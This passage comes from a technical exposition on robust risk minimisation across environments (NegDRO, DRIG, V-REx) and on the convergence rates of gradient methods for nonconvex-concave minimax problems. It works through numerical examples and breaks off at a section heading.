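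F_γ loses convexity before it gains a second local minimum. For γ between 1/3 and 3/5, it bends downward in the middle section but still rises all the way from −1/3 to 3, so −1/3 is the only local minimum. F_γ is still quasiconvex here, which means that the set of points where it lies below any given level is convex. The slope just to the left of b = 3 is 6 − 10γ, which is negative when γ > 3/5, so b = 3 becomes a local minimum. At γ = 1, F_γ rises from 64/9 at b = −1/3 to 18 at b = 2 and then falls to 16 at b = 3. A descent method that starts slightly to the right of b = 2 will move toward b = 3 instead of the lower minimum at b = −1/3.

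In this example, γ = 1/15 is enough to equalise the risks, so larger values bring no benefit and eventually do harm. It is partly luck that such a small value is enough. In Arjovsky's example, the minimiser doesn't reach the causal predictor until γ is far above the value at which the objective stops being convex.

The hump also has a cause that is not specific to squared loss. A convex function that is at most 16 at two points is at most 16 everywhere between them. At b = −1/3 and b = 3, F_γ is at most 16 for every γ. At b = 2 the risks are 11 and 4, so F_γ(2) = 11 + 7γ, which exceeds 16 once γ is above 5/7. The same argument shows that, for any loss and any parameters, if two predictors each have equal risks in all environments and some predictor on the segment between them does not, F_γ loses convexity when γ is large enough, because its value is fixed at the two ends and grows without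 limit at the point between them.

With two environments, convexity can be restored directly, but doing so changes the problem. The corner that favours environment 1 has risk R_1 + γ(R_1 − R_2), so only the risk difference R_1 − R_2 can cause downward curvature. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) penalises a convex version of this difference. The penalty measures distance from a stationary point of R_1 − R_2, using the difference of the two Gram matrices with its eigenvalues replaced by their absolute values. Adding this penalty to the average risk gives the exact worst-case risk over a set of real distributions, with no negative mass, whose second moments satisfy an upper bound.

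However, at a stationary point of the risk difference, the two risks have equal gradients but may have very different values. In the example, R_1 − R_2 = −3b² + 8b + 3 has its stationary point, a maximum, at b = 4/3. The convex penalty is 3(b − 4/3)², so a heavy penalty pulls the predictor to 4/3, where the risks are about 8.78 and 0.44. Berarducci and colleagues give conditions under which the causal coefficients are a stationary point of the risk difference. In that setting the stationary point is a sensible target, but targeting it isn't a way to minimise F_γ.

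### Predictors of any form

A linear predictor can change in only a few directions, so the weighted risk may curve downward in directions the predictor cannot move. Suppose instead that X takes finitely many values and that the prediction f(x) can be set separately for each. Fix the weights w, and let q(x) = Σ_e w_e P_e(x) be the mass that the signed mixture gives to x. Because f(x) affects only the examples with covariates x, the mixed second derivatives of the weighted risk are zero. Under squared loss, its second derivative with respect to f(x) is 2q(x). The weighted risk is therefore convex in f exactly when q(x) ≥ 0 for every x. If q(x) is negative for some x, the weighted risk falls without bound as f(x) moves away from the observed responses.

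For a linear predictor, the weighted sum of Gram matrices is Σ_x q(x) xxᵀ, which can be positive semidefinite even if some of the masses are negative. At the corner worked out earlier for two binary covariates, both outcomes with X₂ = 0 have negative mass. Without a constant term, the second moments are 0.80 for X₁ and 1.70 for X₂, and the cross-moment is 1.12. The determinant is about 0.11, so the risk is still convex. Adding a constant term makes it non-convex, because the predictor can then change its output on examples with X₂ = 0 without changing it on the others. Those examples have a total mass of −0.70, so the risk curves downward in that direction. An unrestricted predictor has two separate directions of downward curvature, one for each negative mass.

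With squared loss, convexity depends only on the mass on x, because the curvature of (y − f(x))² in f(x) is the same for every y. Absolute loss, |y − f(x)|, has a kink at f(x) = y, and negative mass on the pair (x, y) turns that kink upside down. With absolute loss, the objective is therefore convex in an unrestricted predictor only if every pair has nonnegative mass.

The same reasoning applies to F_γ itself. Suppose environment e is strictly worst for some predictor, and some value of x occurs in another environment but never in e. For every positive γ, that value has negative mass at the corner that gives e the largest weight, so F_γ is nonconvex. This usually happens with a finite sample of photographs, because the same image rarely appears in two environments. While e is worst, larger errors on images from the other environments lower the objective, until one of those environments becomes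 the worst.

### What remains of the convex problem

Negative weights cause a problem only in the minimisation over the predictor b. The maximisation over w is unaffected because, for a fixed b, the sum Σ_e w_e R_e(b) is linear in w whatever the signs of the weights. Wang and colleagues therefore describe NegDRO as a nonconvex-concave minimax problem, meaning that the objective is nonconvex in b and concave in w. Without convexity in b, Sion's theorem no longer guarantees a zero duality gap.

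The downward curvature does not let F_γ fall without bound. At γ = 1 in the one-coefficient example, the formula for the middle section is −2b² + 8b + 10, which is the weighted sum with weights 2 and −1. At b = 10 this formula gives −110, but it no longer applies there. Environment 2 has a risk of 324 and environment 1 has 107, so the worst weights are −1 and 2, and F_1(10) = 541. In general, F_γ(b) is at least the average risk R̄(b), because the adversary can always choose equal weights. If the average Gram matrix is positive definite, R̄ goes to infinity in every direction, so F_γ does too, and a global minimum exists.

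The closed form of F_γ, (1 + γm) max_e R_e(b) − γ Σ_e R_e(b), is a difference of two convex functions. Under squared loss, the subtracted function is a quadratic whose curvature is at most 2γλ in any direction, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ_e G_e. Adding γλ‖b‖² to F_γ therefore cancels all the downward curvature and gives a convex function.

Zhu and colleagues call a function δ-weakly convex if it becomes convex after adding (δ/2)‖b‖². F_γ is therefore δ-weakly convex with δ = 2γλ. In the one-coefficient example, λ = 5, so this gives δ = 10 at γ = 1, but δ = 4 is enough. The second derivative in the middle section is −4, and adding 2b² turns that section into the straight line 8b + 10.

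A convex function lies above its tangent line at every point. A weakly convex function satisfies a looser version of this: at every b there is a vector g such that, for all y,

F_γ(y) ≥ F_γ(b) + gᵀ(y − b) − (δ/2)‖y − b‖².

When F_γ is weakly convex, its graph lies above a downward-opening parabola that touches it at b. The slope at b therefore still gives reliable information about nearby predictors, but less about distant ones. F_γ can have smooth humps, but any kinks must point downward. Weak convexity rules out sharp peaks, like the one in −|b| at zero, because adding a quadratic cannot make the function convex there. With absolute loss and a finite sample, however, the subtracted term has kinks, so F_γ may have sharp peaks and fail to be weakly convex.

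The constant δ = 2γλ grows in proportion to γ, but much of this growth comes from the scale of F_γ. Dividing F_γ by 1 + γm, as Wang and colleagues do, keeps the constant below twice the largest eigenvalue of the average Gram matrix for every γ. It also shrinks the differences in objective value between predictors with equal risks by the same factor. In the example at γ = 1, the value at b = −1/3 falls from 64/9 to 64/27, and the value at b = 3 falls from 16 to 16/3.

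## When negative weights leave the objective convex

Under squared loss, F_γ can lose convexity only if some weights are negative, but negative weights alone are not enough. Depending on how the environments differ, the objective can remain a convex quadratic even when the adversary uses weights of 11 and −10.

### One environment that is always the hardest

In Arjovsky's regression example, the relation between Y and its effect X₂ changes from one environment to the next. Suppose instead that these relations are fixed and only the amount of noise changes:

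X₁ = ε₁, Y = X₁ + ε_Y, X₂ = Y + ε₂.

The noise terms are independent and have mean zero. ε_Y has variance 1 everywhere, while ε₁ and ε₂ both have variance s_e in environment e. The error of a linear predictor is

Y − b₁X₁ − b₂X₂ = (1 − b₁ − b₂)ε₁ + (1 − b₂)ε_Y − b₂ε₂,

so its risk is

R_e(b) = (1 − b₂)² + s_e[(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + b₂²].

Take two environments with s₂ > s₁. The expression in square brackets is never negative, so environment 2 has the higher risk for every predictor except the causal one, (1, 0), where the risks tie. The adversary can therefore always use weight 1 + γ on environment 2 and −γ on environment 1. Because the risk is linear in s_e, the weighted sum is the same formula with a larger variance:

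F_γ(b) = (1 − b₂)² + S[(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + b₂²], where S = s₂ + γ(s₂ − s₁).

This is the risk in a population that could exist, one whose noise has variance S, and it is convex for every γ. Setting b₁ = 1 − b₂ removes the first term in the brackets, and minimising over b₂ then gives the predictor (S/(1 + S), 1/(1 + S)). With s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, the results are:

| γ | S | b₁ | b₂ | Risk at s = 1 | Risk at s = 2 | Risk at s = 100 |
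|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.667 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.688 | 6.81 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.923 | 0.077 | 0.858 | 0.864 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 102 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.990 |

The predictor approaches the causal one smoothly, without the jumps in Arjovsky's example. If the noise is normally distributed, the signed mixture at γ = 10 has negative density near the origin. This doesn't matter here, because the squared-loss risk of a linear predictor depends only on second moments, and the signed mixture has the same second moments as a real probability distribution.

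The same reasoning works whenever one environment dominates the others. Let M_e be the matrix of second moments of the covariates and the response together. The risk is a quadratic form in M_e, so environment e has the highest risk for every b exactly when M_e − M_f is positive semidefinite for every other environment f. F_γ is then the risk of a distribution with second moments

M_e + γ Σ_f (M_e − M_f).

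This matrix is positive semidefinite for every γ ≥ 0, so some probability distribution has these second moments and F_γ is convex. An analyst can estimate the matrices M_e from data and check the condition without knowing the causal structure.

Dominance is easy to lose, however. Suppose that in environment 1 the analyst measures Y with an extra error of variance 1/4, which does not affect X₂. Environment 1 now has the higher risk wherever (1 − b₁ − b₂)² + b₂² is below 1/4, a region that includes the causal predictor. Within this region,

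F_γ(b) = (1 − b₂)² + (1 − γ)[(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + b₂²] + (1 + γ)/4,

which curves downward in b₁ when γ > 1. The negative weights also stop being useful. The group DRO solution is (½, ½), with a risk of 0.75 in both environments, and a group DRO solution with equal risks is optimal for every γ.

A constant term in the predictor makes dominance harder. The constant has second moment 1 in every environment, so M_e − M_f has a zero on its diagonal. If M_e − M_f is positive semidefinite, the rest of that row must also be zero, so the covariates and the response must have the same means in all environments. For an unrestricted predictor, one environment can dominate only if all of them have the same covariate distribution. Otherwise some value of x is more common in another environment, and a large enough error at that value makes that environment the worst.

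### A reference environment with less noise

Dominance can also run in the opposite direction, with one environment that is always the easiest. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, use such an environment as the reference for a method called Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG). With a tuning parameter κ ≥ 0 (γ in their notation) and fixed nonnegative weights ω_e that sum to 1, DRIG minimises

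D_κ(b) = min_f R_f(b) + κ Σ_e ω_e [R_e(b) − min_f R_f(b)].

The first term is the risk in the easiest environment, and the second penalises the amount by which the other risks exceed it. If environment 0 is the easiest for every predictor, κ = 0 gives ordinary least squares on environment 0 alone and κ = 1 gives least squares on the pooled data, with environment e weighted by ω_e. The total weight on R_0 is 1 − κ(1 − ω_0), which is negative once κ exceeds 1/(1 − ω_0). If all ω_e are equal, this threshold is 2 for two environments and 1.1 for eleven.

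DRIG is also a worst case over a set of weights. When κ ≥ 1 and all ω_e equal 1/m, D_κ(b) is the highest weighted sum of risks over weights that sum to 1 and are each at most κ/m. The adversary gives the maximum weight to every environment except the easiest, which gets whatever weight makes the total 1. F_γ instead sets a lower limit on each weight, so its negative weights fall on every environment except the hardest.

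The theory assumes a linear structural model, Z = BZ + ε_e in environment e, where Z stacks the covariates and the response. The matrix B of causal coefficients is the same in every environment, and only the noise ε_e changes. Components of the noise may be correlated, which allows for hidden confounders. Let N_e = E[ε_e ε_eᵀ] be the second-moment matrix of the noise. The key assumption is that N_e − N_0 is positive semidefinite for every e, so environment 0 has the least noise in every direction. Shen and colleagues note that this is equivalent to M_e − M_0 being positive semidefinite for every e, where the matrices M_e are observable.

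Under this ordering, environment 0 has the lowest risk for every predictor, so the objective simplifies to

D_κ(b) = R_0(b) + κ Σ_e ω_e [R_e(b) − R_0(b)].

Each difference R_e − R_0 is a quadratic with positive semidefinite Hessian 2(G_e − G_0). The negative weight therefore never removes more curvature than the other environments add, however large κ is.

The robustness theorem in Shen and colleagues concerns a test population with the same B but new noise v. It states that the DRIG solution minimises the highest risk over all v whose second-moment matrix is at most

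N_0 + κ Σ_e ω_e (N_e − N_0),

where "at most" again means that the difference is positive semidefinite. The proof is short. The prediction error is a linear combination aᵀε_e of the noise terms, with a vector a that depends on b but not on the environment. Its expected square is aᵀN_e a, so D_κ(b) is the same quadratic form with the matrix above in place of N_e. No permitted v gives a larger value, and a v whose second moments equal the bound attains it.

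In the two-environment example, with ω_e = ½, DRIG and F_γ are the same objective if κ = 2(1 + γ). The solution at γ = 10 is therefore also the DRIG solution at κ = 22. By the theorem, this predictor minimises the highest risk over all noise vectors whose second-moment matrix is at most diag(12, 1, 12), including vectors with correlated components. With three or more environments the two methods generally differ, because DRIG spreads its positive weight over several environments.

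DRIG generalises anchor regression, an earlier method that protects against shifts in the means of the variables. DRIG also uses differences in variance. In the example all means are zero, so anchor regression gives the pooled least-squares predictor, (0.6, 0.4), for any value of its tuning parameter.

As κ grows without bound, DRIG favours predictors at which the weighted average of the risk gradients equals the gradient in the reference environment, but it does not require the risks to be equal. The limit is the causal predictor if the interventions act on all the covariates but not on Y or any hidden variable. It can be causal even if the noise in Y varies between environments, provided this variation is independent of the interventions on the covariates and Y causes none of the covariates. In that case, equalising the risks would be the wrong aim.

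### The cost of needing a reference

Convexity in DRIG depends on a reference environment that varies less than the others in every direction. A laboratory experiment can provide one by leaving some samples untreated, but data from four hospitals may not include such an environment. Wang and colleagues describe this requirement as more restrictive than the conditions for NegDRO.

The minimum in the original objective automatically selects the easiest environment as the reference. Later versions, such as those in Yang and colleagues and in Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025, *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*), fix the reference in advance. This requires the user to know which environment it is, but gives the solution a closed form. The user multiplies the reference environment's second moments by 1 − κ, adds κ times the weighted average of all the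 environments' second moments, and solves one linear system.

The linear system usually has a solution even if the reference is wrong. In the example, suppose the analyst takes the noisier environment, with s = 2, as the reference and sets κ = 5. The objective is then the risk formula with S = 2 − 5/2 = −½, and it falls without bound as b₁ moves away from 1 with b₂ = 0. The linear system returns (−1, 2), which is a saddle point of this objective. This predictor has a risk of 5 at s = 1 and 9 at s = 2, while the causal predictor has a risk of 1 in both.

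With the minimum in place, the objective cannot fall below the weighted average risk for κ ≥ 1, but it may be nonconvex if the environment with the lowest risk depends on the predictor. Shen and colleagues prove that the objective stays convex under a weaker condition, in which a group of low-noise environments replaces the single reference. Each environment in the group must have second moments no larger than those of any environment outside the group, and no larger than the weighted average of all environments. The robustness guarantee needs a further condition, which held in 3,480 of 10,000 randomly generated sets of three environments that met the weaker condition but had no single reference.

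The ordering also fails in real data. Shen and colleagues predicted the heart rates of intensive-care patients from 31 covariates, training on 784 patients from four regions of the United States and testing on 67 from a Boston hospital. No region satisfied the reference assumption, but DRIG still had a lower test error than group DRO and anchor regression, neither of which improved on pooled least squares. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small test set, and the theorem does not explain it.

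A second experiment used gene-expression data from single cells, with 11,485 untreated cells as a natural reference and ten environments in which researchers had intervened on one gene each. On the 50 test environments where least squares on the untreated cells did worst, DRIG's highest error fell as κ increased and changed little beyond κ = 5. The ordering is doubtful even here, because it requires the second moment of every gene to be at least as large after an intervention as before. Shen and colleagues report that only one of the ten genes, which they chose as the response, had a consistently higher variance in the interventional environments. Shifts in the means could make up for lower variances, but they are not guaranteed to.

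Yang and colleagues point out that DRIG's objective still makes sense when any other predictor, such as a neural network, replaces bᵀX, but the robustness theorem does not carry over. Sola and colleagues first train an encoder to turn the covariates into features that follow a linear structural model, and then apply DRIG to those features. The second step is still a convex problem with a closed-form solution, and it has a robustness guarantee if the encoder recovers the true features up to an invertible linear map and a shift. Before fitting, they subtract the reference environment's means from the data in every environment. Fitting a constant term instead would not be safe, because the ordering would then fail whenever the means differ.

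### Round weight sets and the standard deviation

A ball is a natural alternative to the enlarged simplex W_γ. Let the adversary choose any weights that sum to 1 and lie within Euclidean distance r of equal weights, and write w_e = 1/m + u_e. The u_e sum to zero, so subtracting the average risk R̄ from every risk does not change their contribution:

Σ_e w_e R_e = R̄ + Σ_e u_e (R_e − R̄).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most r times the length of the vector of deviations R_e − R̄. That length is √m times the standard deviation of the risks, so the worst case is

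R̄(b) + r√m · sd(b), where sd(b)² = (1/m) Σ_e [R_e(b) − R̄(b)]².

The adversary reaches this value by making u_e proportional to R_e − R̄. Penalising the standard deviation of the risks is therefore a form of DRO with a round weight set.

For risks of 1, 2 and 4, the average is 2.33 and the standard deviation is 1.25. At r = 1 the worst weights are −0.28, 0.18 and 1.10, and the objective is 4.49. With the ball, each environment's weight rises with its risk, whereas F_γ gives the two easier environments the same negative weight. An environment receives a negative weight only if its risk is more than 1/(r√m) standard deviations below the average.

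If r is at most 1/√(m(m − 1)), every weight in the ball is nonnegative and the objective is convex for any convex risks. This limit is the distance from equal weights to the nearest point where some weight is zero, at which the other m − 1 environments have equal shares. With three environments it is about 0.41, which allows a penalty of at most 0.71 standard deviations. But a ball of this size lies inside the simplex, so it contains only mixtures of the training environments. It therefore allows no extrapolation, and its worst case never exceeds that of group DRO. With three or more environments, the ball does not reach the corners of the simplex, whose distance from the centre is m − 1 times the limit.

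This limit matters much less when the weights apply to single data points. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) starts by bounding a predictor's true risk by the sum of its average training loss, a multiple of √(variance/n), and a smaller term, where n is the number of examples. Minimising the first two terms would trade average loss against variance, but the standard deviation is generally not convex in the predictor, even if the loss is. In the paper's example, the loss is |θ − X|, with X equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The standard deviation of the loss has minima of about 0.71 at θ = ±0.25 and a local maximum of 0.75 at θ = 0, and is constant at 1.41 for |θ| > 2.

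Duchi and Namkoong replace this penalty with the worst case over a χ² ball around the training data. The ball contains all *nonnegative* weights p_i on the n examples that sum to 1 and satisfy ½ Σ_i (np_i − 1)² ≤ ρ. This is a round weight set of radius √(2ρ)/n without the parts where any weight is negative. The resulting objective is convex whenever the loss is. It equals the average loss plus √(2ρ/n) standard deviations exactly when no example's loss is more than √(n/(2ρ)) standard deviations below the average. With 1,000 examples and ρ = 5, this threshold is 10 standard deviations, so removing the negative weights rarely changes the objective.

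If some losses are far enough below the average, the convex version is smaller than the penalised one. Duchi and Namkoong prove that the difference is at most 2Mρ/n for losses in an interval of length M. Kuhn and colleagues give the corresponding upper bound for a general reference distribution and note that many other divergences behave like χ² when the ball is small.

The same replacement would defeat the purpose with environments. There are only a few environments, and the penalty must be large enough to make a predictor stop using a relation that lowers the risk in all of them. Removing the negative weights from a large ball leaves the whole simplex, which turns the objective back into group DRO.

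### The variance penalty in V-REx

V-REx penalises the variance of the risks instead of their standard deviation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* defines its objective as

V_β(b) = Σ_e R_e(b) + β · (1/m) Σ_e [R_e(b) − R̄(b)]², with β ≥ 0.

The formula contains no explicit weights, but its gradient does. Differentiating the variance with respect to one risk R_e gives 2(R_e − R̄)/m, since the terms that come from R̄ cancel. The gradient of V_β is therefore the weighted sum of the risk gradients with weights

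1 + 2β(R_e − R̄)/m.

These weights sum to m. An environment has a negative weight when its risk is more than m/(2β) below the average, and a small gradient step then raises the risk in that environment if the other risks do not change. For risks of 1, 2 and 4, the first weight turns negative at β = 1.125. At β = 3 the weights are −1.67, 0.33 and 4.33. The threshold is an absolute difference in risk, so multiplying the loss by a constant can change which weights are negative. The threshold also depends on how the objective is written. Shen and colleagues state V-REx with the average risk in place of the sum, which moves the threshold to 1/(2β).

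With the variance penalty, the adversary may choose any weights that sum to 1, but its objective is reduced in proportion to their squared distance from equal weights. Small differences between the risks therefore change the weights only slightly. With the standard-deviation penalty, the adversary moves the weights the full distance r from equal weights, however small the differences are.

Negative weights in V-REx do not always make the objective nonconvex, even where the weighted sum of the risks' Hessians has downward curvature. The Hessian of V_β has a second part,

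(2β/m) Σ_e (∇R_e − ∇R̄)(∇R_e − ∇R̄)ᵀ,

which is always positive semidefinite. F_γ has no such term, because it is linear in the risks as long as the same environment stays worst.

The earlier one-coefficient example, where R_1(b) = b² + 7 and R_2(b) = 4(b − 1)², shows how much difference this makes. The second derivative of V_β is lowest at b = 4/3, where it is 10 − 25β, so V_β is convex exactly when β ≤ 0.4. At that point, the weight on environment 2 is negative when β > 0.24. For every β > 0, the weight on environment 1 is negative far enough from the origin, where R_2 is much larger than R_1.

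At β = 0.4, the largest value that keeps the objective convex, the minimiser is b ≈ 0.19, compared with 0.8 for average-risk training. The gap between the two risks falls from 7.48 to 4.43. Narrowing it further requires a nonconvex objective. In the structural example with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, V_β is convex for every β, because the difference R_2 − R_1 is convex and never negative, which makes its square convex.

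## What gradient methods guarantee on nonconvex-concave minimax problems

When F_γ is not convex, a gradient method can still reach a predictor where the objective is nearly flat, within a number of steps that has a known upper bound. That predictor may be far from the best one. The theory behind these bounds covers every problem of the form

min over b of max over w of f(b, w),

where f is smooth (its gradient changes at a bounded rate), concave in w for each b, and possibly nonconvex in b, and w ranges over a bounded convex set. For F_γ, f(b, w) is the weighted risk Σ_e w_e R_e(b) and the set is W_γ. Under squared loss this f is smooth only on a bounded set of predictors, because the risks change ever faster as b grows. The results below therefore apply as long as the method's iterates stay bounded.

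F_γ is an easy case of this class in one respect, because its inner problem has only m variables and a closed-form solution, so all the difficulty is in the outer problem over b.

### The gradient of a maximum

A descent method on F_γ, the outer function of the problem, needs its gradient. Danskin's theorem supplies it. If the worst weights w* at b are unique, then

∇F_γ(b) = Σ_e w*_e ∇R_e(b).

The worst weights may change as b moves, but this does not affect the gradient, because the weighted risk with w* held fixed never exceeds F_γ and equals it at b. The difference between the two functions therefore has a minimum at b, so its gradient there is zero.

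If environments tie for the highest risk at b, F_γ usually has a kink there. Each optimal choice of weights then gives a subgradient, a vector g that satisfies the weak-convexity inequality at b. The set of all subgradients is the subdifferential, and b is stationary if this set contains zero.

The two-environment example, with R_1(b) = b² + 7 and R_2(b) = 4(b − 1)², has three stationary points at γ = 1. At b = 3 both risks are 16, with slopes 6 and 16. The weights (2, −1) give a subgradient of −4, the weights (−1, 2) give 26, and intermediate weights give every value between these. The weights (1.6, −0.6) give zero, so b = 3 is stationary. The point b = −1/3 is also stationary, because the slope of F_1 jumps from −20.7 to 9.3 there. The third stationary point is b = 2, the local maximum between the other two.

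### Near-stationarity at a kink

An algorithm usually stops before it reaches an exact stationary point, so the theory needs a measure of how close it has come. The norm of the gradient works for a smooth function, but not near a kink. For example, the slope of F_1 is −3.96 at b = 2.99 and 26.1 at b = 3.01, although both points are within 0.01 of a stationary point.

The usual remedy is the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of the objective. If F_γ is δ-weakly convex, its envelope is

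M(b) = min over z of [F_γ(z) + δ‖z − b‖²].

M(b) is the lowest value, over all points z, of F_γ(z) plus a penalty proportional to the squared distance between z and b. The penalty outweighs any downward curvature in F_γ, so exactly one point, z_b, attains this minimum. The envelope M has the same minimum value as F_γ, at the same predictors, and its gradient at b is 2δ(b − z_b).

A predictor b is ε-stationary if ‖∇M(b)‖ ≤ ε. Because z_b minimises the expression in brackets, 2δ(b − z_b) is a subgradient of F_γ at z_b. An ε-stationary predictor is therefore within ε/(2δ) of a point that has a subgradient of norm at most ε. In the example, δ = 4 and z_b = 3 for every b between 2.5 and 6.25, so the gradient of the envelope on that interval is 8(b − 3). It is −0.08 at b = 2.99 and 0.08 at b = 3.01.

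### Subgradient descent with the exact worst weights

The simplest method uses the closed form directly. At each step it computes the m risks, finds the worst environment, forms a subgradient g from Danskin's formula, and replaces b with b − ηg, where η is the step size.

How fast this works on weakly convex functions was a long-standing open question, which *Stochastic subgradient method converges at the rate O(k^(−1/4))* (2018) resolved. *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions* (2018) extended the bound to a wider family of methods. The method never computes the envelope, but the proof uses it to track progress. If no subgradient is longer than G, one step changes M by at most

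−(η/2)‖∇M(b)‖² + δη²G².

The first term is the progress and the second is the effect of overshooting. Let Δ be the starting value of F_γ minus its minimum. Summing over T steps with η proportional to 1/√T shows that the average of ‖∇M‖² over the iterates is at most 4G√(δΔ/T). Some iterate, not necessarily the last, is therefore ε-stationary once T reaches 16δΔG²/ε⁴. With a fixed step size of 0.01 in the example, the method approaches b = 3 from the left in steps of about 0.04, overshoots, and jumps back by about 0.26.

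G and δ both grow with γ mostly because F_γ does. A large γ therefore does not by itself slow the method on the rescaled objective F_γ/(1 + γm).

### Gradient descent-ascent

In many minimax problems the inner maximum has no closed form. Gradient descent-ascent then takes one step for each player:

- b moves to b − η_b Σ_e w_e ∇R_e(b);
- w moves to w + η_w (R_1(b), …, R_m(b)), followed by projection back onto W_γ.

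With equal step sizes, the iterates can cycle or diverge. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) analyses a version with a much smaller step size for b than for w. It assumes that f is smooth, that f changes at a bounded rate in b, and that the weight set is bounded. With η_w constant and η_b proportional to ε⁴, the method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations to produce at least one ε-stationary predictor, or 1/ε⁸ if the gradients are noisy.

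The proof is difficult because a tiny change in b can change the best weights completely, so w may never be close to them. Lin and colleagues instead track the gap in objective value between the current weights and the best ones, and this gap changes slowly if b does.

The example shows why the ratio of step sizes, r = η_w/η_b, matters. The predictor b can stay at 3 only if the weights stay at (1.6, −0.6). With those weights, the weighted risk curves downward in b, so in the limit of very small steps, b and the weights spiral away from this point for any r. The upper limit of 2 on the first weight eventually stops the spiral from growing. For large r, b then oscillates around 3 with an amplitude of about 0.57/√r, so it is nearly stationary even though the weights never settle.

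For F_γ with exact risks, descent-ascent is of little use, since finding the best weights only requires comparing m numbers. It is more useful when the risks are estimated from small random batches, because the largest of several noisy estimates is too high on average and the environment that looks worst may change from one batch to the next.

Penalising the adversary for moving the weights also stabilises them. If f is strongly concave in w (curved downward by at least a fixed amount), the best weights are unique, the outer function has a gradient everywhere, and the bound for descent-ascent improves to 1/ε² times the square of a condition number. V-REx has this structure because its adversary is penalised by the squared distance from equal weights. Its inner problem has a closed-form solution, so ordinary gradient descent on V_β needs on the order of 1/ε² steps. The false minimum remains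 even though the penalty smooths the kinks. At β = 2, V_β has a local minimum near b = 2.75 with a value of about 29.5, but its value at b = −1/3 is 14.2.

### Proximal steps and smoothing

A proximal method repeatedly moves from b to z_b, the point that defines the envelope, solving a convex problem each time. In the example, exact solutions give the iterates 2.2, 2.4, 2.8 and 3 from a start of b = 2.1, and 1.8, 1.6, 1.2, 0.4 and −1/3 from a start of b = 1.9.

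*Efficient Algorithms for Smooth Minimax Optimization* (Thekumparampil, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turns this into an algorithm called Prox-DIAG, which solves each convex problem only approximately. It stops when a move lowers the objective by less than 3ε²/(256δ), at which point b is already ε-stationary. Every earlier move lowers the objective by at least that amount, so there are at most about 256δΔ/(3ε²) of them. Each move takes about 1/ε gradient evaluations, for a total of about 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors.

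A variant for the maximum of m functions has the same dependence on ε, with an extra factor of roughly m for evaluating all of them. Thekumparampil and colleagues tested it on random problems much like F_γ, each the maximum of nine quadratics in two variables, eight of which curved downward. It reached high accuracy faster than subgradient descent. With squared loss, a solver that isn't restricted to gradients can do better still. Each convex problem minimises a single number subject to m convex quadratic constraints, and an interior-point solver can do this in on the order of log(1/ε) iterations. The dependence on ε is then close to 1/ε².

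Prox-DIAG uses nested loops. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020) get a similar effect with one loop in *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems*. They add a penalty (p/2)‖b − z‖² to f. Each iteration takes one descent step in b and one ascent step in w, then moves the centre z a small fraction of the way towards b. The slow-moving centre damps the oscillation that plain descent-ascent shows even on f(b, w) = bw.

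This smoothed method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations in general, but only 1/ε² if the outer function is the maximum of finitely many smooth functions, as F_γ is. The faster rate assumes that the iterates stay bounded and that, at every stationary point, each environment tied for the highest risk has a weight strictly above −γ. All three stationary points in the example meet the weight condition. The hidden constant depends on the problem, and the theorem gives no formula for it.

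The table compares these bounds by the extra work needed to halve ε, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Gradient evaluations | Increase when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Descent-ascent with two step sizes | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
| Subgradient descent with exact worst weights | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times |
| Prox-DIAG | 1/ε³ | 8 times |
| Smoothed descent-ascent, finite maximum | 1/ε² | 4 times |

The last row uses a weaker measure of accuracy, which requires the pair (b, w) to be nearly stationary. This means that neither player can improve more than slightly by following its own gradient within the permitted set. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, show that a pair may have to be stationary to accuracy of order ε² before its b is guaranteed to be stationary for the outer function to accuracy of order ε.

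### The best possible rates

For the general problem class, Pan, Zheng and Li (2026) prove in *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* that any deterministic method using only function values and gradients needs, in the worst case, on the order of 1/ε³ evaluations to make b nearly stationary and 1/ε^(5/2) to make the pair nearly stationary. Their algorithm attains both rates without the logarithmic factors of earlier methods. Zhang, Xu and So (2026), in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, reach the same rates with a single loop and at most three gradient evaluations per iteration.

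Gradient noise makes the general problem much harder. Wu, Gu and Yang (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, prove a lower bound of order 1/ε⁶ for noisy gradients, which matches the best known algorithm. The bound covers methods that keep each variable at zero until some gradient is nonzero in that variable. Variance reduction, which reuses earlier gradients to cancel part of the noise, does not improve the exponent. Song and Xu (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Stochastic First-Order Algorithms with Variance Reduction*, obtain the same 1/ε⁶ term for a class of algorithms that allows it.

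A closed-form inner maximum can avoid some of this computation. Zhu and colleagues use one to rewrite their penalised average loss as a two-level expectation, and their method needs only on the order of 1/ε³ samples.

We can infer little from these lower bounds about F_γ with a handful of environments. In the construction that Pan and colleagues use for the 1/ε³ bound, the variables form a long chain, and each gradient reveals at most one more link. The chain has on the order of 1/ε² stages, each with on the order of 1/ε variables for the maximiser. The maximiser therefore has more variables as the required accuracy increases, whereas a study of four hospitals has four weights at any accuracy. Rates such as 1/ε² remain possible for such a study.

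### When the stationary point is the wrong one

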